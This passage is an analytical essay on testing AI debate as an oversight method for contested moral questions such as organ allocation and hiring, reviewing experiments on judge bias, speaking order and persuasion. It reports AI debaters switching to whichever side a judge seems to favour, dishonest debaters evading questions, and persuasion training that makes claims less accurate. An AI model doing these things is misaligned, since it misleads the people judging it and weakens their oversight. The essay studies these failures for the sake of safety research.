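Researchers may know something about the right answer without knowing all of it. When the Future of Life Institute asked Irving what success would mean for a normative question, he returned to the experiment with résumés that differ only in the name. Perhaps nobody knows whether the applicant deserves an interview, but Irving was confident that the name should not affect the decision.

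Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) ran that experiment in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. Most employers received four different résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, one résumé had a name common among White Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other had a name common among African Americans, such as Lakisha Washington. Because they assigned the names at random, the two groups of applicants were equally qualified on average.

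Employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names. A White-sounding name raised the chance of a callback about as much as eight more years of experience. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for applicants with White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for the others. The study measured callbacks, not job offers, and some employers may not have noticed the names or connected them with race.

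This could become a test of debate if one debater argued for interviewing the applicant and the other argued against. The two versions of each résumé would go to different judges, since a judge who saw both would guess the purpose. An opponent could easily expose an open appeal to the name, but a debater might exploit the name indirectly, for instance by questioning whether the applicant would "fit in". The test could detect this even if neither the judge nor the researchers recognised the hint, because only the name differs between the two debates.

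In an invented example with 100 résumé pairs, the decisions made without debate differ in 18 pairs, and the applicant with the White-sounding name gets the interview each time. With debate, this happens in only 7 pairs, so the bias falls by 11 percentage points. With a separate set of 100 pairs for each condition, the margin of error for that drop would be about nine points. If each résumé either deserves an interview or does not, exactly one decision is wrong in a pair where the decisions differ, but both could be right or both wrong in a pair where they match.

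| | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with different decisions | 18 | 7 |
| Pairs with the same decision | 82 | 93 |
| Fewest possible wrong decisions out of 200 | 18 | 7 |
| Most possible wrong decisions out of 200 | 182 | 193 |

Debate has removed some errors that the name must have caused, but nothing shows that the remaining decisions were right. A judge who rejected every applicant would have no differing pairs. Similarly, in the original experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan found equal treatment for 88% of the advertisements, mostly because 83% produced no callbacks for anyone. Among the 220 that did produce a callback, employers favoured White-sounding names in 111 and African-American-sounding names in 46.

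*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of AI hiring systems, includes a partial safeguard against this. It varies the applicant's name and also tests a version of the résumé with three required qualifications removed. A good judge should ignore the name but notice the missing qualifications. Researchers should also count differences in both directions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) compared 14 language models on 24,024 paired job applications each and found that the direction of bias had reversed between older and newer models. A debater who warned about racism in every case might likewise push a judge too far the other way.

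If debate fails the résumé test, that is strong evidence against using it for hiring, because researchers can recognise the mistake without a theory of fair hiring. But the test works only for features that everyone agrees are irrelevant. Researchers could change a kidney patient's name and require the same verdict, but they could not do this with the patient's age, because people disagree about whether age should matter.

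### Two experts who agree

Irving's other suggestion was to find two experts who agree on an answer and flip a coin to decide which one must argue against it. For example, two medical ethicists might agree that a competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion even if they will die without it. Many people without their training might think doctors should override the refusal, so the opposite answer is plausible. If judges usually side with the honest expert, debate has helped them reach the answer the experts accept.

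The result depends on how well the insincere expert argues. An honest debater might win only because the other was a poor liar, and Irving and Askell want to know whether honesty wins against the best strategy available. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that AI debaters can have a similar weakness. Researchers would therefore need to let debaters practise the dishonest side and keep the ones who win most often.

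A debate can also fail simply because the judge misunderstands the question. In one of OpenAI's first expert debates, about a question in theoretical computer science, even the judge who was in the room picked the liar. Irving, the honest debater, told the Future of Life Institute that the judge had misunderstood the question from the start and that nobody had noticed. In the next debate, the organisers let the judge ask questions throughout.

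The OpenAI team went on to develop the method with physics problems. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes their work in late 2019 on questions such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Early debates missed this target even with very capable judges who spent about an hour, because dishonest debaters evaded questions and steered attention away from their weakest points.

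Barnes and colleagues wanted questions with "clearly one right answer". While preparing the dishonest side, they sometimes found a reasonable case for another answer. They treated this as a flaw in the question, which they could often fix by rewording it. That makes sense in physics, but a contested moral question has a reasonable case for more than one answer, so selecting questions this way would exclude the ones that most need testing.

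Success on agreed cases may not carry over to contested ones, partly because a judge could be excellent at spotting a bad argument and poor at weighing good ones. Experts may agree about the transfusion because the arguments against it are weak, in which case the judge only has to recognize that the dishonest debater's arguments are bad. In the kidney case, both debaters have good arguments, and the judge has to weigh them against each other.

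The evidence that the benefits of debate carry over from one question to another is weak, even for factual questions. Carro and colleagues had some judges read a debate on one claim and then answer a question about another claim on the same topic. For example, a judge might read about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the paper describes as a transfer of the benefit, but the change was far from statistically significant.

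Researchers could test debate on moral questions where 99%, 90%, 80% and 70% of experts agree. If judges sided with the majority less often as agreement fell, debate might also work poorly on questions that split experts evenly. But the majority's answer is a less reliable standard when more experts disagree, so the decline could mean that the judges were getting worse or that the majority was wrong more often. Even near-unanimous experts can be mistaken. Doctors once widely accepted hiding a terminal diagnosis from a patient, and most would now reject it.

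### The same case presented differently

Another group of tests changes something that should not matter and checks whether the verdict stays the same. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) gives the general form. If several inputs x₁, x₂, … are related in some way P, then a system's answers to them, f(x₁), f(x₂), …, should be related in a corresponding way Q:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

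For the résumés, P means that the inputs differ only in the name, and Q means that the decisions are the same. For the kidney, researchers could change who speaks last, which AI system defends which patient, or whether the younger patient "would gain 25 years" or "would lose 25 years without the transplant". Carro and colleagues already ran each debate twice, with the positions of the arguments swapped, to cancel out any advantage of position. The same design could show how often position changes a verdict.

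The 2023 framework assumes that a correct answer exists, even if it is unknown. If a chess program gives contradictory assessments of one position, at least one must be wrong, but two conflicting verdicts about the kidney might both be acceptable. Failing the test would still matter, because a patient's chance of treatment would depend on the order of speeches. The size of the effect matters too. People change some of their answers to kidney cases even when nothing about the case changes, so researchers should also repeat debates unchanged to measure how often the verdict varies anyway.

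Passing is weaker evidence, because a judge with a firm prejudice might give the same wrong verdict in every order and wording.

Economists have long faced a similar problem when they ask people how much they would pay for something that nobody sells, such as cleaner rivers. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) applied the economists' methods to language models. They asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for a policy that would improve water quality but raise its taxes. Alexander and Kling did not know the right vote, but they could predict how the advice should change as the policy's details changed. Support should fall as the tax rises, for instance, and a policy should be worth at least as much as one that delivers only part of the same improvement.

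Alexander and Kling conclude that consistent answers are not necessarily accurate. One of the older models, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave consistent advice that ignored the cost. At a household income of $75,000, it recommended voting yes in all 600 first-round trials, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years. When asked instead for the highest tax worth paying, its typical answers ranged from $575 to $1,650, even though the household in this version was richer. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, met every prediction the researchers could score. But they valued the improvements at about four and six times as much as the people in the original survey had, and the tests could not show whether the people or the models were closer to the truth.

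This approach also suggests a test for the kidney debate. If the older patient had waited nine years instead of seven, the judge should not become less likely to choose that patient. The same goes for the younger patient if they stood to gain 30 years instead of 25. A judge whose verdicts moved in the wrong direction would be making a mistake on almost any view of who should get the kidney.

But a judge who cares only about years of life and one who cares only about waiting time could both pass all these tests while choosing different patients. If there is a single right answer, one of them is wrong, and more tests of this kind would not show which.

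### The same judge after long study

Supporters who see debate as an aid to reflection could compare a judge's verdict after a debate with what the same judge concludes after studying the question for much longer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* mentions the judgments of people given more time as one possible standard for identifying good judges. A member of a transplant committee might judge one-hour debates on 100 organ allocation cases, then spend several months reading about transplant ethics and talking to patients before deciding the same cases again.

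Suppose the member's first impressions match their later decisions in 60 cases, and their verdicts after the debates match in 75. That would suggest that an hour of debate moved the member part of the way toward the views they would reach after months of study. If the verdicts matched in only 50 cases, debate would seem to have led the member away from those views. A perfect match would be unlikely, because the member's answers would probably vary a little anyway.

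A member who remembers the debates might defend their earlier verdicts, or look for reading that supports the arguments they found convincing. Researchers could avoid this by having the member study first, but then the debates would have less to add. They could also randomly assign similar people to hear debates or to study. This would show whether the two groups reach similar decisions overall, but not whether debate leads each person to their own considered view.

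The member could also spend months reading one-sided material, or study carefully and keep a prejudice that nobody had challenged. So if debate and study led to different answers, researchers would have to find out why before concluding that the debate had failed. Irving and Askell acknowledge a similar limit in selecting good judges. They hope to find methods that work without a source of truth, but say that experimenters will need one to check whether those methods work.

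### Comparing debate with other formats

Researchers may learn more by comparing debate formats than by asking whether debate works. Irving and Askell doubt that a result such as "this kind of debate finds the truth" would still hold for much more advanced AI systems. They think a finding that one format reliably works better than another is more likely to hold.

In the invented résumé example, the decisions differed in 18 pairs without help and in 7 with debate. If they differed in 12 pairs with consultancy, debate would be the best of the three at keeping the name from affecting the decision. Barnes and colleagues considered two other baselines: the judge's answer before seeing any argument and the answer after reading a single explanation for one side. These would help show whether an improvement came from having an opponent or just from having more to read.

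When nobody knows the answer, researchers cannot count how often a consultant misleads the judge. In the kidney example, they could randomly assign the consultant a patient to argue for and measure how much the assignment changes the judges' choices. Suppose judges choose the younger patient 80% of the time when the consultant argues for that patient, and 20% of the time when the consultant argues for the older one. The assignment has then changed the result by 60 percentage points. If changing the debaters or the order of speeches in a debate changed the result by only 10 points, the verdict would depend much less on who was speaking. However, judges who never changed their minds would score zero on this measure, so researchers would also have to check that judges respond to relevant information.

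One format could do best on the résumé test and worst on the order test, so choosing a format would require judging which failure matters more. The ranking of formats could also change as debaters improve. For example, a debater that wins by evading questions may do well in a free exchange and badly under cross-examination, until it learns to handle cross-examination too.

### Scoring the defence

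Other researchers examine the reasoning in a debate instead of looking for a correct verdict. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) measures how debates written by AI systems express and organise values, compared with human debates. People rate the texts without knowing where they came from. The paper presents its measures as descriptive, so they could show, for example, that AI debaters neglected fairness, but not that a verdict was unfair.

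Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, argue that debate's need for a known answer makes it less useful for contested questions. They test whether a model can defend whatever moral verdict it reaches. The model first answers one of 200 ambiguous dilemmas. Another AI model identifies the type of argument in the answer, such as an appeal to consequences or to a rule, and asks the standard critical questions for that type. Two AI judges then score whether the premises of the replies are acceptable, relevant and sufficient to support the conclusion.

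The nine models tested generally defended their verdicts well. But for each model that could be checked, the public argument differed in type from the one in its reasoning on at least 20% of the dilemmas. Both AI judges were among the nine models, so they may have favoured arguments like their own, although people reviewed the cases where the judges disagreed about whether a defence had failed.

Researchers could ask the winner of a debate, or the judge, the same kind of questions. A good score would show that the reasons for the verdict could withstand standard objections, but not that the other verdict was worse, because Henselmans and colleagues designed the scoring so that an argument from consequences and an argument from duty can both score well. A low score would be more informative if the defence contradicted itself or relied on a false premise, because the judge would then have a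 reason to reconsider, whichever patient they had chosen.

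## What experiments show about judges and moral arguments

Few researchers have had AI systems debate moral questions in front of a judge. The most detailed attempt is *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). Most of the team behind it later ran the 2026 experiment on little-known technologies. The team wanted to test the central claim of debate, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, on questions without a known answer. They counted a debater as lying if it defended a position it did not believe.

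### Four debaters and 145 questions

The researchers collected 300 subjective questions. Most were moral scenarios, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. Fifty were contested questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The researchers asked four models, all since superseded, every question five times (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) and treated each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model contradicted itself, which left 145.

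Dropping those questions made it more likely that the models had stable positions to argue for or against, but it probably also removed many of the hardest dilemmas. The researchers would have dropped the kidney case if a single model had answered it inconsistently. The remaining questions include some that few people would find difficult, such as whether a judge should take a large bribe and whether a student should look up answers during an online exam.

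Every pair of models debated every question, and each debater had three turns of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged the debates. In sequential debates, the second debater read the first one's latest argument before replying. In simultaneous debates, both wrote at the same time and could see only the earlier rounds. The researchers also ran consultancies.

### Choosing the side the judge seems to favour

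Before each sequential debate and each consultancy, the researchers described the judge to one of the models and asked that model to choose a side to defend. They wrote the description to conflict with the model's own view. In one example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution had to persuade a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour. Without a description of the judge, they rarely abandoned their own view.

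Having an opponent did not reliably make the models stick to their beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancies, and the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates.

The researchers had told the models that their goal was to convince the judge, so switching was a sensible way to follow instructions. It does not show that the models would abandon their views when asked for honest advice. But training on verdicts would give debaters the same goal. If both kidney debaters had learned that a committee member favoured patients who had waited longest, both might choose to defend the older patient. To prevent this, the hospital could assign the sides, as the researchers did with the second debater, or hide the member's identity. Hiding it would help less if the debaters had been trained on that member's past verdicts, because they would already have learned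 what the member tends to favour.

### Does believing an argument make it more convincing?

The researchers rated the debaters on the Elo scale, which is best known from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the chance that the first wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

In simultaneous debates, o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had a rating of −88.3, which implies a 76% chance of o3 winning a debate between them. It won 80% of their debates. All four models were rated higher in debates where they defended their own view than in debates where they argued against it. Consultants also won more often when they agreed with the position they defended.

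The paper concludes that these results support the central claim of debate, but the consultancy result is a reason to doubt this. A consultant has no opponent to refute its lies, so something else must explain why it did better when it argued sincerely. The same cause might explain the advantage in debates.

One possible cause is that the judge agreed with the debaters. The researchers did not measure the judge's views on the questions. Suppose all four debaters and the judge think taking a bribe is wrong. Each debater will then tend to win when it condemns the bribe and lose when it defends the bribe, even if it argues both sides equally well. A better test would compare two models of similar skill defending the same side of the same question, when only one of them believes that side is right. If that model won more often, the judge's opinion could not explain the difference.

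The researchers acknowledge that even then, the result would concern persuasiveness, not accuracy. They also say that their measure of belief is relatively weak and that an AI judge may not respond to moral arguments as people do.

Another result makes their conclusion harder to interpret. They asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides of a question. It tended to rate the argument against the debater's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest this may be because lying takes effort, which can lead people to tell longer and more elaborate stories, but they say it is unclear whether this applies to AI systems. The unpopular side may also need more explanation, as defending a bribe does compared with condemning it. Whatever the reason, rewarding debaters for winning could encourage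 different behaviour from rewarding them for high-quality arguments.

### A judge who keeps picking the same side

The judge ruled on each question many times, after hearing different debaters. It usually chose the same side, as the table shows. As a baseline, the last column gives the average for a judge who flipped a coin each time, because even random verdicts usually favour one side slightly.

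| Format | Verdicts per question | Share for the judge's more frequent side | Share with coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Sequential debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The researchers think that the judge's prior beliefs substantially influenced its verdicts. That is plausible, but the same pattern could arise if one side had better arguments. For example, a good judge should condemn the bribe whichever model argues for taking it. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would at least need to know what the judge thought before each debate. If it almost always kept its initial opinion, the debates had little effect. If it often changed its mind and kept ending up on the same side, the arguments were probably responsible, although they might have been good or merely persuasive.

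### Who speaks last

Each pair of models had 290 sequential debates, so the second speaker should have won about 145 if the order made no difference. In every pair except o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, five of the six, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain. The researchers attribute this advantage to the second speaker having an extra chance to attack and the last word.

The second speaker's advantage could also have come from the side it defended. The first speaker chose its side, and it often went against its own belief to pick the one that the description of the judge favoured. That left the second speaker with the side the first speaker believed. But the description was false, because the researchers had told the real judge only to be objective. If the judge tended to share the debaters' beliefs, the second speaker would often have had the easier side. Assigning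 the sides at random would show how much of the advantage came from speaking last.

The format also affected which model seemed more persuasive. Gemini 2.0 Flash was rated slightly higher than GPT-4o in sequential debates (−53.8 against −59.8) but much lower in simultaneous debates (−88.3 against −35.3). Carro and colleagues used only simultaneous debates in 2026, partly because of the earlier result about the second speaker.

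AI systems can also influence one another when there is no separate judge. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025), Sachdeva and van Nuenen had three models discuss and decide who was to blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed theirs in 28% to 41%. But when the models took turns, GPT-4.1 tended to conform to the answers given before its own. The simultaneous discussions alone could therefore have made its moral views look more stable than they were.

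The order in which people consider moral cases can also affect their judgements, even if they are experts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave professional philosophers and other people moral cases in different orders, including versions of the trolley problem, which asks whether someone may kill one person to save five from a runaway trolley. People often accept diverting the trolley onto the one person but reject pushing someone into its path. The order influenced philosophers' judgements about as much as those of the other groups. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

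In a follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effect of order. The effect was also no smaller among philosophers who said they had expertise on the issue or had held a stable opinion about it before the experiment.

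These results weaken the case for making debate reliable by choosing expert judges. They also support the worry that the order in which people encounter cases or arguments could affect the conclusions they reach on reflection. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants only paused briefly, and nobody argued with them. A debater could point out that the judge had treated two similar cases differently, which might help the judge notice the effect of order.

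### Judges who start with opposite beliefs

Carro and colleagues chose factual questions for their 2026 experiment so that they could score the judges' answers. They explain that people often hold their strongest beliefs on subjects that have no agreed answer, such as polarised political issues. An experiment on such subjects could show that debate changes people's beliefs, but not that it improves their judgement. They say that subjective questions would need different measures, such as bias and fairness, and they plan to study these questions separately.

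*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* comes closer to a disagreement about values, because its judges held opposing views on COVID-19. The researchers recruited 68 people in the United States. Half accepted the mainstream scientific view, and half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The judges assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, before and after questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The AI systems could cite both reliable sources and misinformation.

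| Judges' prior view | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The abstract reports that judges with mainstream views were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. For sceptical judges, the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The difference was larger for the mainstream group because consultancy made those judges less accurate.

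The comparison with consultancy may also be biased towards debate. All the judges did consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful and more practised. This matters less for measuring how much their accuracy changed over each debate, though careful judges may also benefit most from debates.

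It is encouraging that people with opposite beliefs improved by about the same amount, because views on COVID-19, like many moral views, are often tied to politics and identity. But the debaters had evidence to cite. According to an AI analysis of their tactics, they relied mainly on evidence that contradicted the other side and rarely appealed to emotion. New evidence could not settle the kidney case, because the committee already knows the relevant facts.

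### When debate makes judges more certain of opposite views

In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debates sometimes moved AI judges with opposite beliefs further apart. The researchers instructed copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about a technology, then had them judge debates on specific claims about it. After the debates, accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false belief. Consultancy moved the two groups closer together, with accuracy falling from 92% to 75% among judges with the true belief and rising from 11% to 21% among those with the false belief.

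Other models responded differently. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when the model started with the false belief. The judges' instructions were to answer from an assigned perspective but to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons. A judge might have treated this as a role to play, which may also explain part of the result.

Still, the pattern in the experiment would be hard to interpret in a moral debate. If one committee member became more certain that the younger patient should receive the kidney and another became more certain that the older patient should, both might say the debate had clarified their views. Nobody could tell which of them, if either, had become less accurate.

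Researchers can check how far to trust a judge's confidence only when they know the right answers. Among Carro and colleagues' human judges, 61.3% were right after reading a debate, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. But in the COVID-19 study, mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became 20 points more confident, while those who were wrong both before and after a debate gained about 10 points.

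### Agreement among judges

Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss each debate in panels of three. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. The pressure to conform was more likely to move minority judges away from the right answer (25.8% of the time when they held it) than towards it (17.7% of the time when they didn't).

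Panels that combined different models and personalities showed the reverse pattern. In groups of seven, 11.1% of minority judges with the true belief gave it up, and 27.8% of those with the false belief switched to the true one. The difference was less clear in groups of three. The researchers could not tell whether the benefit came from using different models or from giving them different personalities.

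Discussion did not help the human judges either. Their accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after they discussed it with one another. Taking a majority vote of their separate answers seemed to work better. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards.

On a panel of identical AI judges deciding who should get the kidney, a judge in the minority might likewise give in to the others. The hospital might then take the panel's agreement as a sign that the debate had worked. Asking the judges to vote before they talk would at least record their original disagreement.

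AI judges may also fail to represent the people they stand in for. In the COVID-19 study, the researchers gave GPT-4o the background and beliefs of each human judge. When the debaters knew this profile, the AI judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. But they gave the same verdict as their human counterparts in only 66.1% of debates, slightly less often than GPT-4o did without a profile. Disagreeing with a person can make an AI judge more accurate on a factual question, but it is an error if the AI's task is to represent that person's values on a committee.

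The researchers also tested 184 claims about climate change, but only with AI judges. About four in five of these claims were true, so a judge that called every claim true would have seemed fairly accurate.

### The values AI debaters appeal to

*Value-Rich, Differently Organized* compares how humans and five AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, debated the same 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions. The researchers used AI to label each argument using a standard list of ten values, such as security, achievement, tradition and care for others.

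The AI debates drew on slightly more values than the human debates, with averages between 5.4 and 5.6 compared with 4.9. They also emphasised somewhat different values. On average, only about two of the three most prominent values in an AI debate were also among the top three in the human debate on the same topic.

The difference was clearest within a single speech. To measure how widely a speech spread its appeals, the researchers used entropy,

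H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where p(v) is the share of the speech's appeals that concern value v. A speech that appeals to only one value scores zero, and the score is highest when a speech gives all ten values equal weight. Human speeches averaged 1.25 and AI speeches between 1.47 and 1.55.

One hundred and twenty members of university debating teams rated the debates blind. On a seven-point scale, they rated the values in GPT-5.4's debates slightly clearer than those in the human debates (6.01 against 5.77). But they gave the human debates the highest score for focus and preferred them in 74% of direct comparisons of focus.

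An unfocused speech could make it harder for a judge to find the real disagreement. Suppose a debater argues that the younger patient should get the kidney because of lost years of life, the needs of the patient's family, future achievements and the good of society. Each point gives the judge another reason to agree, but the judge may not notice that most of them have nothing to do with whether time spent waiting gives a patient a claim to the kidney. Under Bench-Capon's model, a debater facing an unknown judge has a reason to argue this way, because the judge may rank at least one of these values highly. The study did not measure whether such speeches are more persuasive.

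The AI debaters also tended to appeal to the same values throughout a debate, while the human debaters shifted more. The researchers say this could be a sign of coherence or of failing to adapt as the exchange develops. Failing to adapt would be a serious weakness in a debate about values, since the opponent's replies are supposed to change what the debaters discuss.

### Moral arguments that changed what people did

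People sometimes act on moral arguments, which is some evidence that debates about values can do more than sway feelings. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. The students read an article, had the option of watching a related video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. The researchers then examined campus food receipts for 495 of them. Among purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% for students who had studied the ethics of eating meat and stayed at 52% for the others.

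*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), by the same researchers, tested whether the video had mattered more than the argument. All 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half also watched a video with footage from factory farms. The video made no detectable difference to their opinions or to their willingness to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for a day. Among the students whose purchases the researchers could track, the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%.

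Lindauer and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison in *Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior*. One appeal gave a philosophical argument for helping distant people in poverty, and another showed a picture of a child in need. Both increased donations, and their effects did not differ significantly.

These experiments suggest that an argument can change behaviour without vivid images. They do not show that people respond more to good arguments than to bad ones, because the students did not hear an equally polished but flawed argument. The researchers also did not assign anyone to dispute the case for vegetarianism, although some students may have done so in the discussions. A person who thinks eating meat is permissible could accept every result and still say that the class had talked students into a mistake.

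### Good reasons and effective persuasion

An experiment can separate good reasons from effective persuasion if the researchers know which arguments are good or can independently check the claims in them. The consultancies in the COVID-19 study allow this comparison. Judges who began with the wrong answer changed their minds in 74.7% of the 83 sessions where the consultant argued for the right one. Judges who began with the right answer changed their minds in 50.7% of the 140 sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong one.

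The truth was therefore more persuasive than falsehood, even without an opponent, although a single GPT-4o consultant could still talk people out of a correct belief about half the time. Without the labels, the researchers would have known only that consultants changed the judge's mind in about 60% of the sessions where the two disagreed. An experiment on the kidney question could measure how often judges changed their minds, but not which changes were good and which were bad.

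In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change people's views on 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of the models' claims. Almost 77,000 people took part. Special training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. These methods worked mainly by getting the models to put more information into their arguments, but they also tended to make the claims less accurate.

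This finding matters for debate because training on verdicts also rewards persuasion. The participants talked to one AI system with no opponent to correct it, so the result may be closer to what would happen in consultancy than in debate. An opponent who could check the claims might remove much of the benefit of making them up. On a political or moral question, though, the judge would still have to decide which accurate claims should count most.

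The most capable AI systems may now be more persuasive than the people best trained to resist or answer them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at persuading people to donate real money. A donation shows that someone changed their behaviour, but not whether they learned of a good cause or gave in to pressure. Researchers could learn more by telling donors afterwards how the AI had tried to persuade them, having a critic present the strongest case against giving, and then offering a refund. Donors who still wanted to give would have had a chance to reconsider, although the AI might have changed their values so thoroughly that the critic could not change their minds.
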